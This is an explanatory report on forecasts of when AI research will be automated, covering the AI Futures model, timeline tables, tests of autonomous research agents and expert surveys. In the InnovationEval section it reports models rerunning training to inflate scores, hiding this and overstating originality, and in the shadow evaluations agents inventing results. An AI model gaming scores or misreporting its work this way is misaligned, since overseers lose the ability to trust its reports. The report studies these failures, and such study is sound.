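The second stage of the model runs from AC to SAR. Once experiment compute is the bottleneck, speeding up coding further adds little, but better research taste gets more out of each experiment.

Two parameters largely determine how long this stage takes. The first is how much more value the best researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher does. In August, Lifland raised his median estimate of this ratio from 3.7 to 4. The second is how fast AI's taste improves, measured in standard deviations of human researchers' ability per year of progress at the 2025 pace. Lifland put it at 2.3, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3.

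For most of the model's history, the second number was estimated from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures of ability. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) now measures it directly, using eight open-ended AI research problems given to 20 AI models and 24 human experts. Each AI model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. A run ended after 40 hours of computation on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time.

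Taste here means how efficiently a researcher uses experiment compute. A researcher who matches an expert's score with half the compute has twice the taste. Compared with the best human attempt on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the taste, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

If those experts are comparable to the median researcher at a leading company, Opus 5.5 is more than halfway from the median to Lifland's estimate for the best researcher, on a logarithmic scale. But an SAR also has to choose worthwhile problems, which this comparison doesn't test because Sherburn supplied them. The trend is even harder to use, because it depends on how taste is measured. The taste of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025 when measured as compute efficiency, after doubling every 14 months before that.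 It has doubled every 14.6 months throughout when measured by final scores on the same problems. One possible reason for the difference is that extra compute adds little to an already high score, so a small improvement in the score counts as a large gain in compute efficiency.

The third stage begins when AI does all the research. The AI Futures Project asks whether better taste alone, without more chips or better coding, would make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. As with the returns to research, r, the gains would have to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but here they come from better researchers rather than more of them.

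In the median case of the December 2025 version of the model, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations the doublings got shorter, and in 17% they shortened by 30% or more each time. A simulation in which doublings get longer can still reach far more capable AI, because the company keeps adding chips. The settings that make coding improve quickly tend to make taste improve quickly too, so simulations with an early AC usually have a faster third stage. Kokotajlo doubts that this link is right. He argues that if AC comes late, companies will have accumulated a great deal of compute by then, and progress afterwards could be extremely fast.

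### Which numbers are measured

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The table shows which of the main parameters fall into each group.

| Parameter | Basis |
|---|---|
| Growth in chips and staff | Past data, then a projection |
| Growth in time horizons | METR's measurements |
| Time horizon or revenue at AC | Judgement |
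| Present coding uplift | Judgement, informed by trials and surveys |
| Ceiling of the automation curve | Judgement |
| Speed at which taste improves | AI's progress on other abilities, adjusted for early results from tests of taste |
| Gap between the best and median researchers | Judgement, adjusted for the same tests |

Even a model's measured inputs go out of date. Halstead noted in August that nobody had updated the projections of chips and staff since December, although he by then expected more spending on AI than before.

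A model's structure can matter as much as its inputs. The December 2025 version predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than AC, about five years later than the same team's April 2025 model, published with *AI 2027*. About two of those years came from assuming AI would contribute less to research before full automation, partly because the old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas and had a bug that exaggerated AI's contribution. Including experiment compute in the model, projecting slower growth in chips and staff, and revising other parameters each added about another year.

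A later correction affected the third stage. In early versions, the simulated company benefited from a software improvement as soon as its researchers found it. A real company has to train a new model before most improvements can make its AI researchers better. The August version simulates the leading model's training run and includes this delay. In the simulations, the change made progress after AC somewhat slower and very fast progress less likely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites the omission as an example of a step that a simplified model can miss. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead allowed for other missing steps by requiring at least six months between AC and AI that outperforms experts in every field.

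### The authors' forecasts over a year

The forecasts below include each author's adjustments to the model's output, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | – | late 2029 | – |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | – | mid-2028 | – |
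| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | – | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | – | end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | All the authors | SAR | – | during 2027 | – |

(The April update gives Lifland's previous median as early 2032, not mid-2032.)

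The April change came mostly from time horizons. According to the AI Futures Project, METR's revised tasks and newly tested models led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. The August change was small, even though the group had rebuilt much of the method.

The November change was much larger. An SAR must also qualify as an AC, so Lifland's August median for SAR could not consistently have been earlier than his August median for AC, January 2030. His SAR median therefore moved at least two years earlier over three months. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

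### The November move to 2027

Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest single reason for the change. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

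That number is uncertain. The same calculation gives 1.2 with METR's low figure for the overall acceleration (1.3) and 2.4 with its high figure (3). It gives about 1.4 with an overall acceleration of 2 and Tadepalli's 44% share for AI.

The group then used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive.

| What the method extends | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at the present faster pace | July or September 2027 |
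| Labour uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |
| Shares of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Software feedback, in a simple model by Tom Davidson | during 2027 |
| AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The first method gives two dates because forecasters can either set every parameter to its median or draw values from the whole range and take the median result. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the two results can differ significantly. The dates in the fourth row depend on when AI began helping. If staff reports are accurate, AI was already helping a year ago, and the method gives December. If AI began helping within the past year, its help has grown faster, and the method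 gives July.

A rough calculation shows why the taste method gives such early dates. Suppose ability among researchers follows a bell curve, so the best of about 500 is three standard deviations above the median. With Kokotajlo's slope, AI's taste rises by three standard deviations in a year at the 2025 pace, or in six months at twice that pace. At the faster pace, an AI that matched the median researcher in September 2026 would match the best one by March 2027, even with no further acceleration.

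For the last method in the table, the forecasters run the full model many times with different parameter values and discard every run in which AI had not sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November 2026. The dates in the remaining runs form the new forecast. Few runs remain, because such an acceleration was rare even with the settings of Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Because of this head start and further automation, this method gives an earlier date than the simple extension of taste.

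Filtering works well if the true situation resembles one of the runs. If something outside the model caused the acceleration, the filter keeps runs that reached 1.7 for the wrong reason. Experiment compute is an important example because the model uses a fixed projection of it. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips than projected, the filter would keep runs in which AI produced the gains that actually came from the chips, and those runs would extend the gains into 2027.

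The dates also depend on how the factor reached its present value. A run in which it rose from 1.05 in May to 1.7 in November is accelerating much faster than one in which it rose from 1.2 to 1.7. When Lifland and colleagues also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the remaining runs gave later dates. Most of the methods in the table rely on METR's assessment or on figures from Anthropic, so they are not independent evidence. The simplest methods also leave out further feedback from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier.

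In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) modifies the November model by splitting research taste into two skills. The first is finding small experiments whose gains survive at full scale, which a company can check and therefore train. The second, which he calls validity, is telling whether a measured gain makes the model better at real work, and it is hard to score. If both skills improve by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July. If validity improves by only half a standard deviation, it arrives in February 2029.

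Neither rate for validity was measured. The slower one fits the pattern in METR's and Redwood Research's tests, where AI does best on work that a computer can check. *TasteVal* cannot show which rate is right, because its problems come with a score. A better test would compare the gains that AI researchers predict for real users with what those users later find, but only AI companies have enough data to run it.

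Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should have moved earlier but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He notes that small differences in how fast an exponential process accelerates can produce very different dates. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no deliberate slowdown and nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

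## Tests of whether AI can do research unaided

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 assume that AI will soon master the parts of research it still does badly. To identify those parts, which a trend line does not show, several groups have given AI agents research projects to carry out alone and studied where the agents fail.

### Kinds of test

In the simplest tests, an agent gets some code and a score to improve. In Autoresearch, a small example by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for a fixed time, checks the score and tries again. According to Fortune (2026), some critics thought it was little more than AutoML, a kind of automated search over experiments that large AI companies have used for years.

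Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a test with 153 runs by 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 chips for up to eight days and tried to speed up the training of a small model. The company is not convinced that methods found this way would work in full-sized training runs.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on a task closer to what AI companies do. The agents had to turn small, raw language models into useful assistants with limited computing power. Scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months, according to Clark in *LLMs training other LLMs*. Versions of the small models that people had tuned scored 51%, according to *AI R&D Automation*.

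In other tests, an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. On one of these, CORE-Bench, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. An agent that does well can install software, run experiments and read the results, but someone else has already had the idea and shown that it works.

In an open-ended test, the agent gets a question and has to decide for itself what would answer it. People have to score the result because no program can. Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, and one of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 passed the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues consider this weak evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees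 disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

In October 2026, Epoch AI published InnovationEval, a test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes the experiment. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which neither of the two main models tested had seen.

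*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a training method called SDPO. When a model practises programming through reinforcement learning, it usually gets a single score for each attempt. A program with one faulty line can get the same zero as one that is wrong throughout, so the model learns little about where it went wrong. SDPO also uses feedback that the practice environment already produces, such as error messages. The model processes its attempt again with this feedback included, and training moves its original predictions towards the new ones. This gives it guidance on each part of the attempt without needing a stronger model as a teacher.

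Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up. Epoch AI then compared their improvement over the existing method with SDPO's.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from repeating runs. After adjusting for both, Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

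Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and used the best outcomes. Training results vary by chance, and if they follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical run. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating. Either way, people would have to check all such work, which removes part of the benefit of automating it.

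Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not acknowledge this, although it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. Neither model matched the original paper's results, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

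Astra's higher score is therefore no evidence that newer models are more inventive. If a model remembers the answer, the test measures only how well it can carry out a known idea. The newer models' failures still suggest that agents have trouble with execution as well as invention. To measure invention in each new generation of models, Epoch AI will need a method published after those models' training data ends.

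The experiment covers only one method, and the comparison is demanding. People chose SDPO knowing it had succeeded, but counted every attempt by the agents, whether or not it worked. Many human projects with the same budget would also have fallen short of SDPO.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues used what they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One question was how to control a language model's personality traits. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions.

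The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credit, its own computer and web access. They did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing GPU machines that kept crashing. The organizers fixed one bug in the agents' scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts.

The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with ideas much like the authors' own early ones but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other abandoned six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued in its paper that none could work.

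An AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a better design. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold, in case their own scaffold was limiting the agents' performance. Sol had similar problems, although it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and had almost nothing left for improving the paper.

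The sample was very small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Bias probably did not decide the result, since the agents' own reviewer rejected the papers too. The result's importance for AI development is less clear, because Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much frontier progress depends on open-ended questions. If Jack Clark is right that most of that progress is routine, agents could contribute a great deal without writing a good paper.

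Tests of newer models have also found weaknesses in open-ended work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark of 25 machine learning problems in which agents have twelve hours to devise their own experiments and ways of measuring success. All five models tested fell below the target.

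### Problems on which agents beat people

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which AI agents did much better than the company's own researchers. The agents studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. People may face the same difficulty if they have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

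PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's score after the weak model has supervised it, "teacher" is the weak model's own score, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean a student score of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Anthropic reports that two researchers reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 after spending seven days on four existing methods. AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Both models were small, with about 4 billion parameters in the student and 0.5 billion in the teacher.

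According to *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, the nine agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared a forum and could submit their results to a scoring server. Each started with a different, loosely worded direction so they would not all pursue the same idea. More detailed instructions made the results worse.

The agents worked for about 800 hours in total. Two researchers working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of that. This makes the result weaker evidence that an agent does better research per hour than a person. The difference in hours matters less to a forecast of AI development, because a company can buy 800 agent-hours far more easily than it can hire people for the same time.

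In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy. The best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The improvement also appeared outside the benchmark, in a separate audit of the model's behaviour over long conversations.

AI has also improved code that AI systems run on. In January 2026, a system called TTT-Discover, which keeps training its model while it works on a problem, optimized a GPU program for a calculation in the protein-folding model AlphaFold. Its version beat the best human ones by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task accepted the result as genuine and said its strategy resembled that of the best human entries but was better executed.

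OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to completing a full research cycle when it carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder describes the prompt as fairly underspecified, and OpenAI said the work saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the models' 81-page system card does not mention this work. Without a record of what people specified and corrected, outsiders cannot tell how independently Sol worked.

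### Why agents succeed at some projects and fail at others

| Project | Who chose the problem | Check on the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Anthropic's researchers | Scoring server | PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for people |
| AlphaFold code | Expert engineers | Measured performance | More than 15% better than people |
| InnovationEval | Epoch AI | Score, then human review | 15% of the human gain for Sol, no improvement for Fable 5 |
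| Unpublished questions | The papers' authors | The same authors | Two rejections |

As on Redwood Research's self-checking software tasks, the agents did best where a computer could score each attempt and so expose bad decisions early. Suppose a project depends on ten decisions and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If mistakes go undetected, the agent will get all ten right in only 35% of projects. If a test reveals each mistake and the agent can try once more with the same chance of success, it will get all ten right in 90% of projects.

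Agents can be creative in some fields. METR's *Q* (2026), a set of notes on how much AI has accelerated discovery, describes how an Anthropic result on the Riemann hypothesis began. An employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. But a mathematician can check a proof line by line, whereas no such procedure shows that an experiment used the right data or was worth running.

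Agents in InnovationEval also had an automatic score to raise, but they did not match the human result. One likely reason is that this result was stronger than the one in Anthropic's experiment. The InnovationEval agents had to match SDPO, a new method good enough to publish, while Anthropic's researchers had spent a week on existing methods. Anthropic's agents therefore beat a week of skilled work, which is a lower standard than matching a successful research project.

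Public demonstrations also differ from frontier research in how long each experiment takes. A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* notes that most use models about the size of GPT-2, so an experiment takes minutes and an agent loses little time when one fails. One trial of later-stage training on a frontier model can take weeks. An agent that succeeds by trying hundreds of variations would need much better judgement to do well at that scale.

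People chose the problem in all four projects, so the choice of problem cannot explain why two succeeded and two failed. This also means none of the projects tested whether AI can choose a problem itself, which is an important part of an SAR's job. METR warns that even when a discovery involved no expert prompting, people may have supplied expertise by choosing the problem, training the model or verifying the answer.

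In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and turned them into five papers. AI reviewers found the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but rated them low on novelty. The kind of research also changed with the one or two sentences people used to set the area. The Decoder reports Anthropic's much stronger claim that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction in its work with Claude. Those few decisions could still include the most important ones, such as which projects to fund.

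The projects also differed in how errors were caught. In the shadow evaluations, assistant agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the agent in charge noticed every time because it had been told to check their work. In InnovationEval, the agents in charge inflated the scores themselves, and people found out by reading the transcripts. A-EVO Lab caught a similar problem by checking a score its agents did not control. In one round of its automatic training loop, the internal score jumped to 0.93 while the score on a public leaderboard stayed at 0.85. The loop then changed its strategy, and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86.

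### Whether AI can improve itself without human-made evaluations

The successes all depended on problems and scores that people had set up. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that current systems rely on such outside help because they fall below a threshold for sustained self-improvement. They cite studies in which models that criticized and revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds and sometimes made the answers worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, selects changes by their scores on human-made programming benchmarks.

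The idea of a threshold comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. In the 1940s he argued that machines below a critical complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build equally or more complex ones. A machine that reproduces itself needs a description of itself as well as working parts. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that a program can have such a description. For any computable procedure Q that takes a program's text and an input x, there is a program e for which

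e(x) = Q(text of e, x)

The program e behaves as if it could read its own text, so it can simulate itself, change the copy and compare the two. Zhang and colleagues call this ability introspection, and propose that AI needs it to keep improving itself without outside help. They think current language models have only a partial form of it, because they cannot fully inspect or alter the numbers and mechanisms that produce their behaviour.

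The theorem shows that introspective programs can exist, but not that language models fall below the threshold, a claim Zhang and colleagues describe as an assessment of how the models are built. The need for introspection is also doubtful outside their formal setting. Human researchers have improved AI for decades without a complete description of their own brains, by building new systems, testing them and keeping what works. AI agents can do the same, because they can read a company's training code and measure how a successor performs.

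Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. AI companies already develop models without such a procedure. They need only enough evidence that a new model is better at the work they care about, and they sometimes misjudge whether it is.

The evidence shows that a self-improvement loop needs information from outside the model, but that information doesn't have to come from human judgement. It can come from compiler errors or the time a training run takes. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs experiments on hundreds of AI-generated research ideas in parallel and returns the results as feedback. People built the system, but they don't have to judge each idea.

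AI can also use tests that people wrote in advance to guide its own development for a while. These tests stop being useful when models approach the maximum score, as happened to CORE-Bench about fifteen months after models scored 21.5%. If AI accelerates its own development, models will reach that point sooner. AI will therefore have to write new tests if it is to continue its development for years without people.

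AI is not yet good at designing evaluations unaided. In November 2026, METR's researchers scored evaluations designed by AI models, and Newsroom America reports that they did not consider any of them useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. If that improvement continues, AI development could stop depending on human-made evaluations.

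AI-written evaluations would still have to measure the right thing. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues cite, improves its evaluators alongside its agents and limits how the evaluators change so that the agents have a stable target. But an evaluator and an agent can improve together at something nobody wants, as happened on a small scale with A-EVO Lab's internal score. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations rejected two bad papers, which is promising, but Kirgis and colleagues had no good paper to test it on.

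A laboratory could reach Clark's milestone, in which AI builds its own successor, while still relying on evaluations that people wrote. For later successors to keep improving, AI would also have to notice when those evaluations no longer measured useful progress and replace them.

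## Expert surveys, personal probabilities and company targets

Every model that forecasts when AI research will be automated contains guesses, such as how much AI must raise engineers' productivity before a company could do without them. Forecasters can instead ask people when they expect a milestone, or why they doubt it. Someone who trains AI systems may know of obstacles that no model includes. People can also consider factors that have no trend to extrapolate, such as whether a company would let its systems work unsupervised. But their judgement is not independent of the models, because many of them have read the models' forecasts and seen METR's graph of time horizons.

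### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 AI researchers invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The 14 main questions covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, whether companies would release the systems involved, and how to limit the risks. Participants did not have to give a date or a probability, so the study is more useful for understanding their reasoning than for estimating timing.

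| View | Participants |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| AI will progress from helping with code to doing research by itself | 17 |
| Technical constraints cast doubt on explosive growth | 16 |
| Having research ideas is a different skill from carrying them out | 15 |
| Computing power could limit progress | 11 |
| AI cannot improve itself recursively | 2 |

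Most of these figures count people who raised a point, so the others did not necessarily disagree. Of the 25 participants, 17 described a path to autonomous AI researchers and 16 doubted explosive growth, so at least eight did both. Those views are compatible if the returns to research, r, are below 1.

Participants disagreed most about whether incremental improvements would be enough. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought they would, while academics more often named obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. The academics also disagreed among themselves. One professor described AI research as an enormous search through design choices and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A PhD student, by contrast, thought language models could not produce an idea that changes the field, partly because nobody can recognize such an idea in advance. Two other participants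 also thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty of both.

Participants also expected the evidence to become harder to see. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep their best research systems private, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons for keeping them private were that a release would help competitors and that the company could use its scarce chips more profitably for its own research.

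The counts are approximate. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted the transcripts for the comparisons between groups. The interviewer asked about the scenario *AI 2027* before asking about feedback loops and intelligence explosions, and described it to anyone who had not read it. That order may have made the scenario seem like the standard view to accept or reject.

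### The disagreement at the CSET workshop

Field and colleagues documented what researchers believe. In July 2025, Toner and colleagues organized a Georgetown workshop that also examined why discussion had not brought people closer to agreement. Over a day and a half, participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society kept talking past one another because they had different ideas of what happens as AI takes over research tasks.

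| Picture | What happens as AI does more | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Faster research soon removes each remaining bottleneck | Research speeds up tenfold, then a hundredfold, and people drop out |
| Fizzle | AI does more of the work, but each gain in ability takes more effort | Capabilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks stay with people and set the overall pace | Progress stays manageable |
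| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

The participants with strong views formed two groups. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still worse than people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle this dispute in advance, because each group can explain away results that seem to contradict it. For example, AI systems at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. The group expecting slower progress could attribute this to a lack of general intelligence, while the other group could blame a shortage of good software tools that somebody would soon fix. Likewise, if AI automates more tasks every month, a sceptic can answer that those tasks were the ones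 that were easy to specify and check.

The four pictures make different predictions, but the decisive evidence may come late. The expanding-pie picture would be wrong if research kept accelerating while companies needed steadily fewer people. Setting the direction of research is probably among the last tasks that AI will master, so there may be little data on it until shortly before full automation. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 gave outsiders more evidence than the workshop's participants had, and the debate then shifted to whether AI or extra compute had caused the doubling.

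Participants also disagreed about whether an AI that can do AI research could do much else. The answer depends on how much data such a system needs to learn an unfamiliar job, and on how much other fields rely on slow experiments in which each result determines the next step. Toner and colleagues thought measurements could help, such as tracking whether AI learns new tasks from less data as research becomes more automated. If skills in AI research do not transfer easily, AI might run an AI laboratory's research long before it could run a chip factory.

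### From Clark's evidence to his 60%

In May 2026, Clark, in *Import AI 455*, put the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement at 60% or more by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027. His argument has roughly six steps:

1. AI writes real software well. The best score on SWE-Bench, a test made of actual programming problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%.
2. AI is also good at other parts of the research job. On an Anthropic test of making a small model train faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
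3. Much of a researcher's work consists of jobs that take a few hours, which AI can now do, and AI agents can manage other agents to put the pieces together.
4. AI can therefore automate most of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it.
5. The field advances mainly through engineering, with only occasional need for a radical idea.
6. If scaling continues to work, models may become creative enough to supply those ideas too.

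Only the first two steps are measurements. The third and fourth rest on Clark's judgement that a system that does the parts well can do the whole job. The shadow evaluations give a reason to doubt this, because the agents did all the engineering and still wrote papers that the experts rejected. The fifth is his interpretation of the field's history. The sixth has the least evidence, and he gives the need for creativity as his reason for not expecting the milestone in 2027. One of his examples is a Gemini model that mathematicians used on about 700 open problems. It produced 13 solutions, and they thought one was interesting.

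Clark gives no formula connecting these steps to 60%. He did not expect the milestone in 2026, so his forecasts imply about a 30% chance that it arrives by the end of 2027, rising to 60% by the end of 2028. If it has not arrived by the end of 2027, he must therefore give it a chance of about 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of arriving during 2028. He says that failure by the end of 2028 would reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods, which people would have to fix with a new invention, so his chance for 2029 should be much lower than 43%.

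Evidence since May is mixed. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a far more creative result than anything Clark could cite, although he warned that mathematics might be unusually open to AI. But in Epoch AI's test, AI failed to match a recent human invention in AI training.

Clark also words the milestone in more than one way. The essay first describes a system that could plausibly build its successor, but by the end it describes a frontier model able to train one. Training a successor with a known method is much easier than working out a better method, so a reader who sees only the later wording may think the milestone is closer than Clark meant.

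Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a much lower figure that spring, about 26% for full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028. He defined full automation as the point at which a company that fired everyone in AI R&D would slow down by only around 5%. He gave 30% to a weaker milestone, at which the company would do better with its latest AI and none of those people than with the people and only the AI of 2020. His figure is lower than Clark's 60% partly because Clark's definition requires no particular speed. Greenblatt also thought that, at its current rate of improvement, AI was at least several years from matching the best experts' research taste.

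Personal probabilities can change quickly. After GPT-5 came out in 2025, Greenblatt decided that full automation within three years was about half as likely as he had thought. Early in 2026 he nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15%. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier at about the same time. Greenblatt also reported that his forecast dates had moved noticeably later within a week because he had thought about them more.

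### Panels and markets

A panel averages out some of this instability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). In spring 2026, the panel answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). For this question, AGI meant a commercial system that "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

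The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. An expert could give these answers and still expect automated AI research much sooner, because the question covers every office job and requires most of the panel to agree.

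A small pilot by METR and the institute came closer to the question of self-sustaining research. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), forecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow at least as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among eight specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. This suggests the superforecasters mainly doubted that AI would become that capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the pilot as evidence that experts disagree, but 18 participants are too few for the exact percentages to be reliable.

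Prediction market questions are worded closer to the milestone. One question, *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1" Machine Learning R&D risk level?*, depends on Google reporting a system that "can fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost", compared with people who use AI tools. In October 2026 the forecasting service FutureSearch (2026) gave about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its current thresholds for AI R&D before the end of 2027. Both forecasts depend partly on what Google chooses to disclose.

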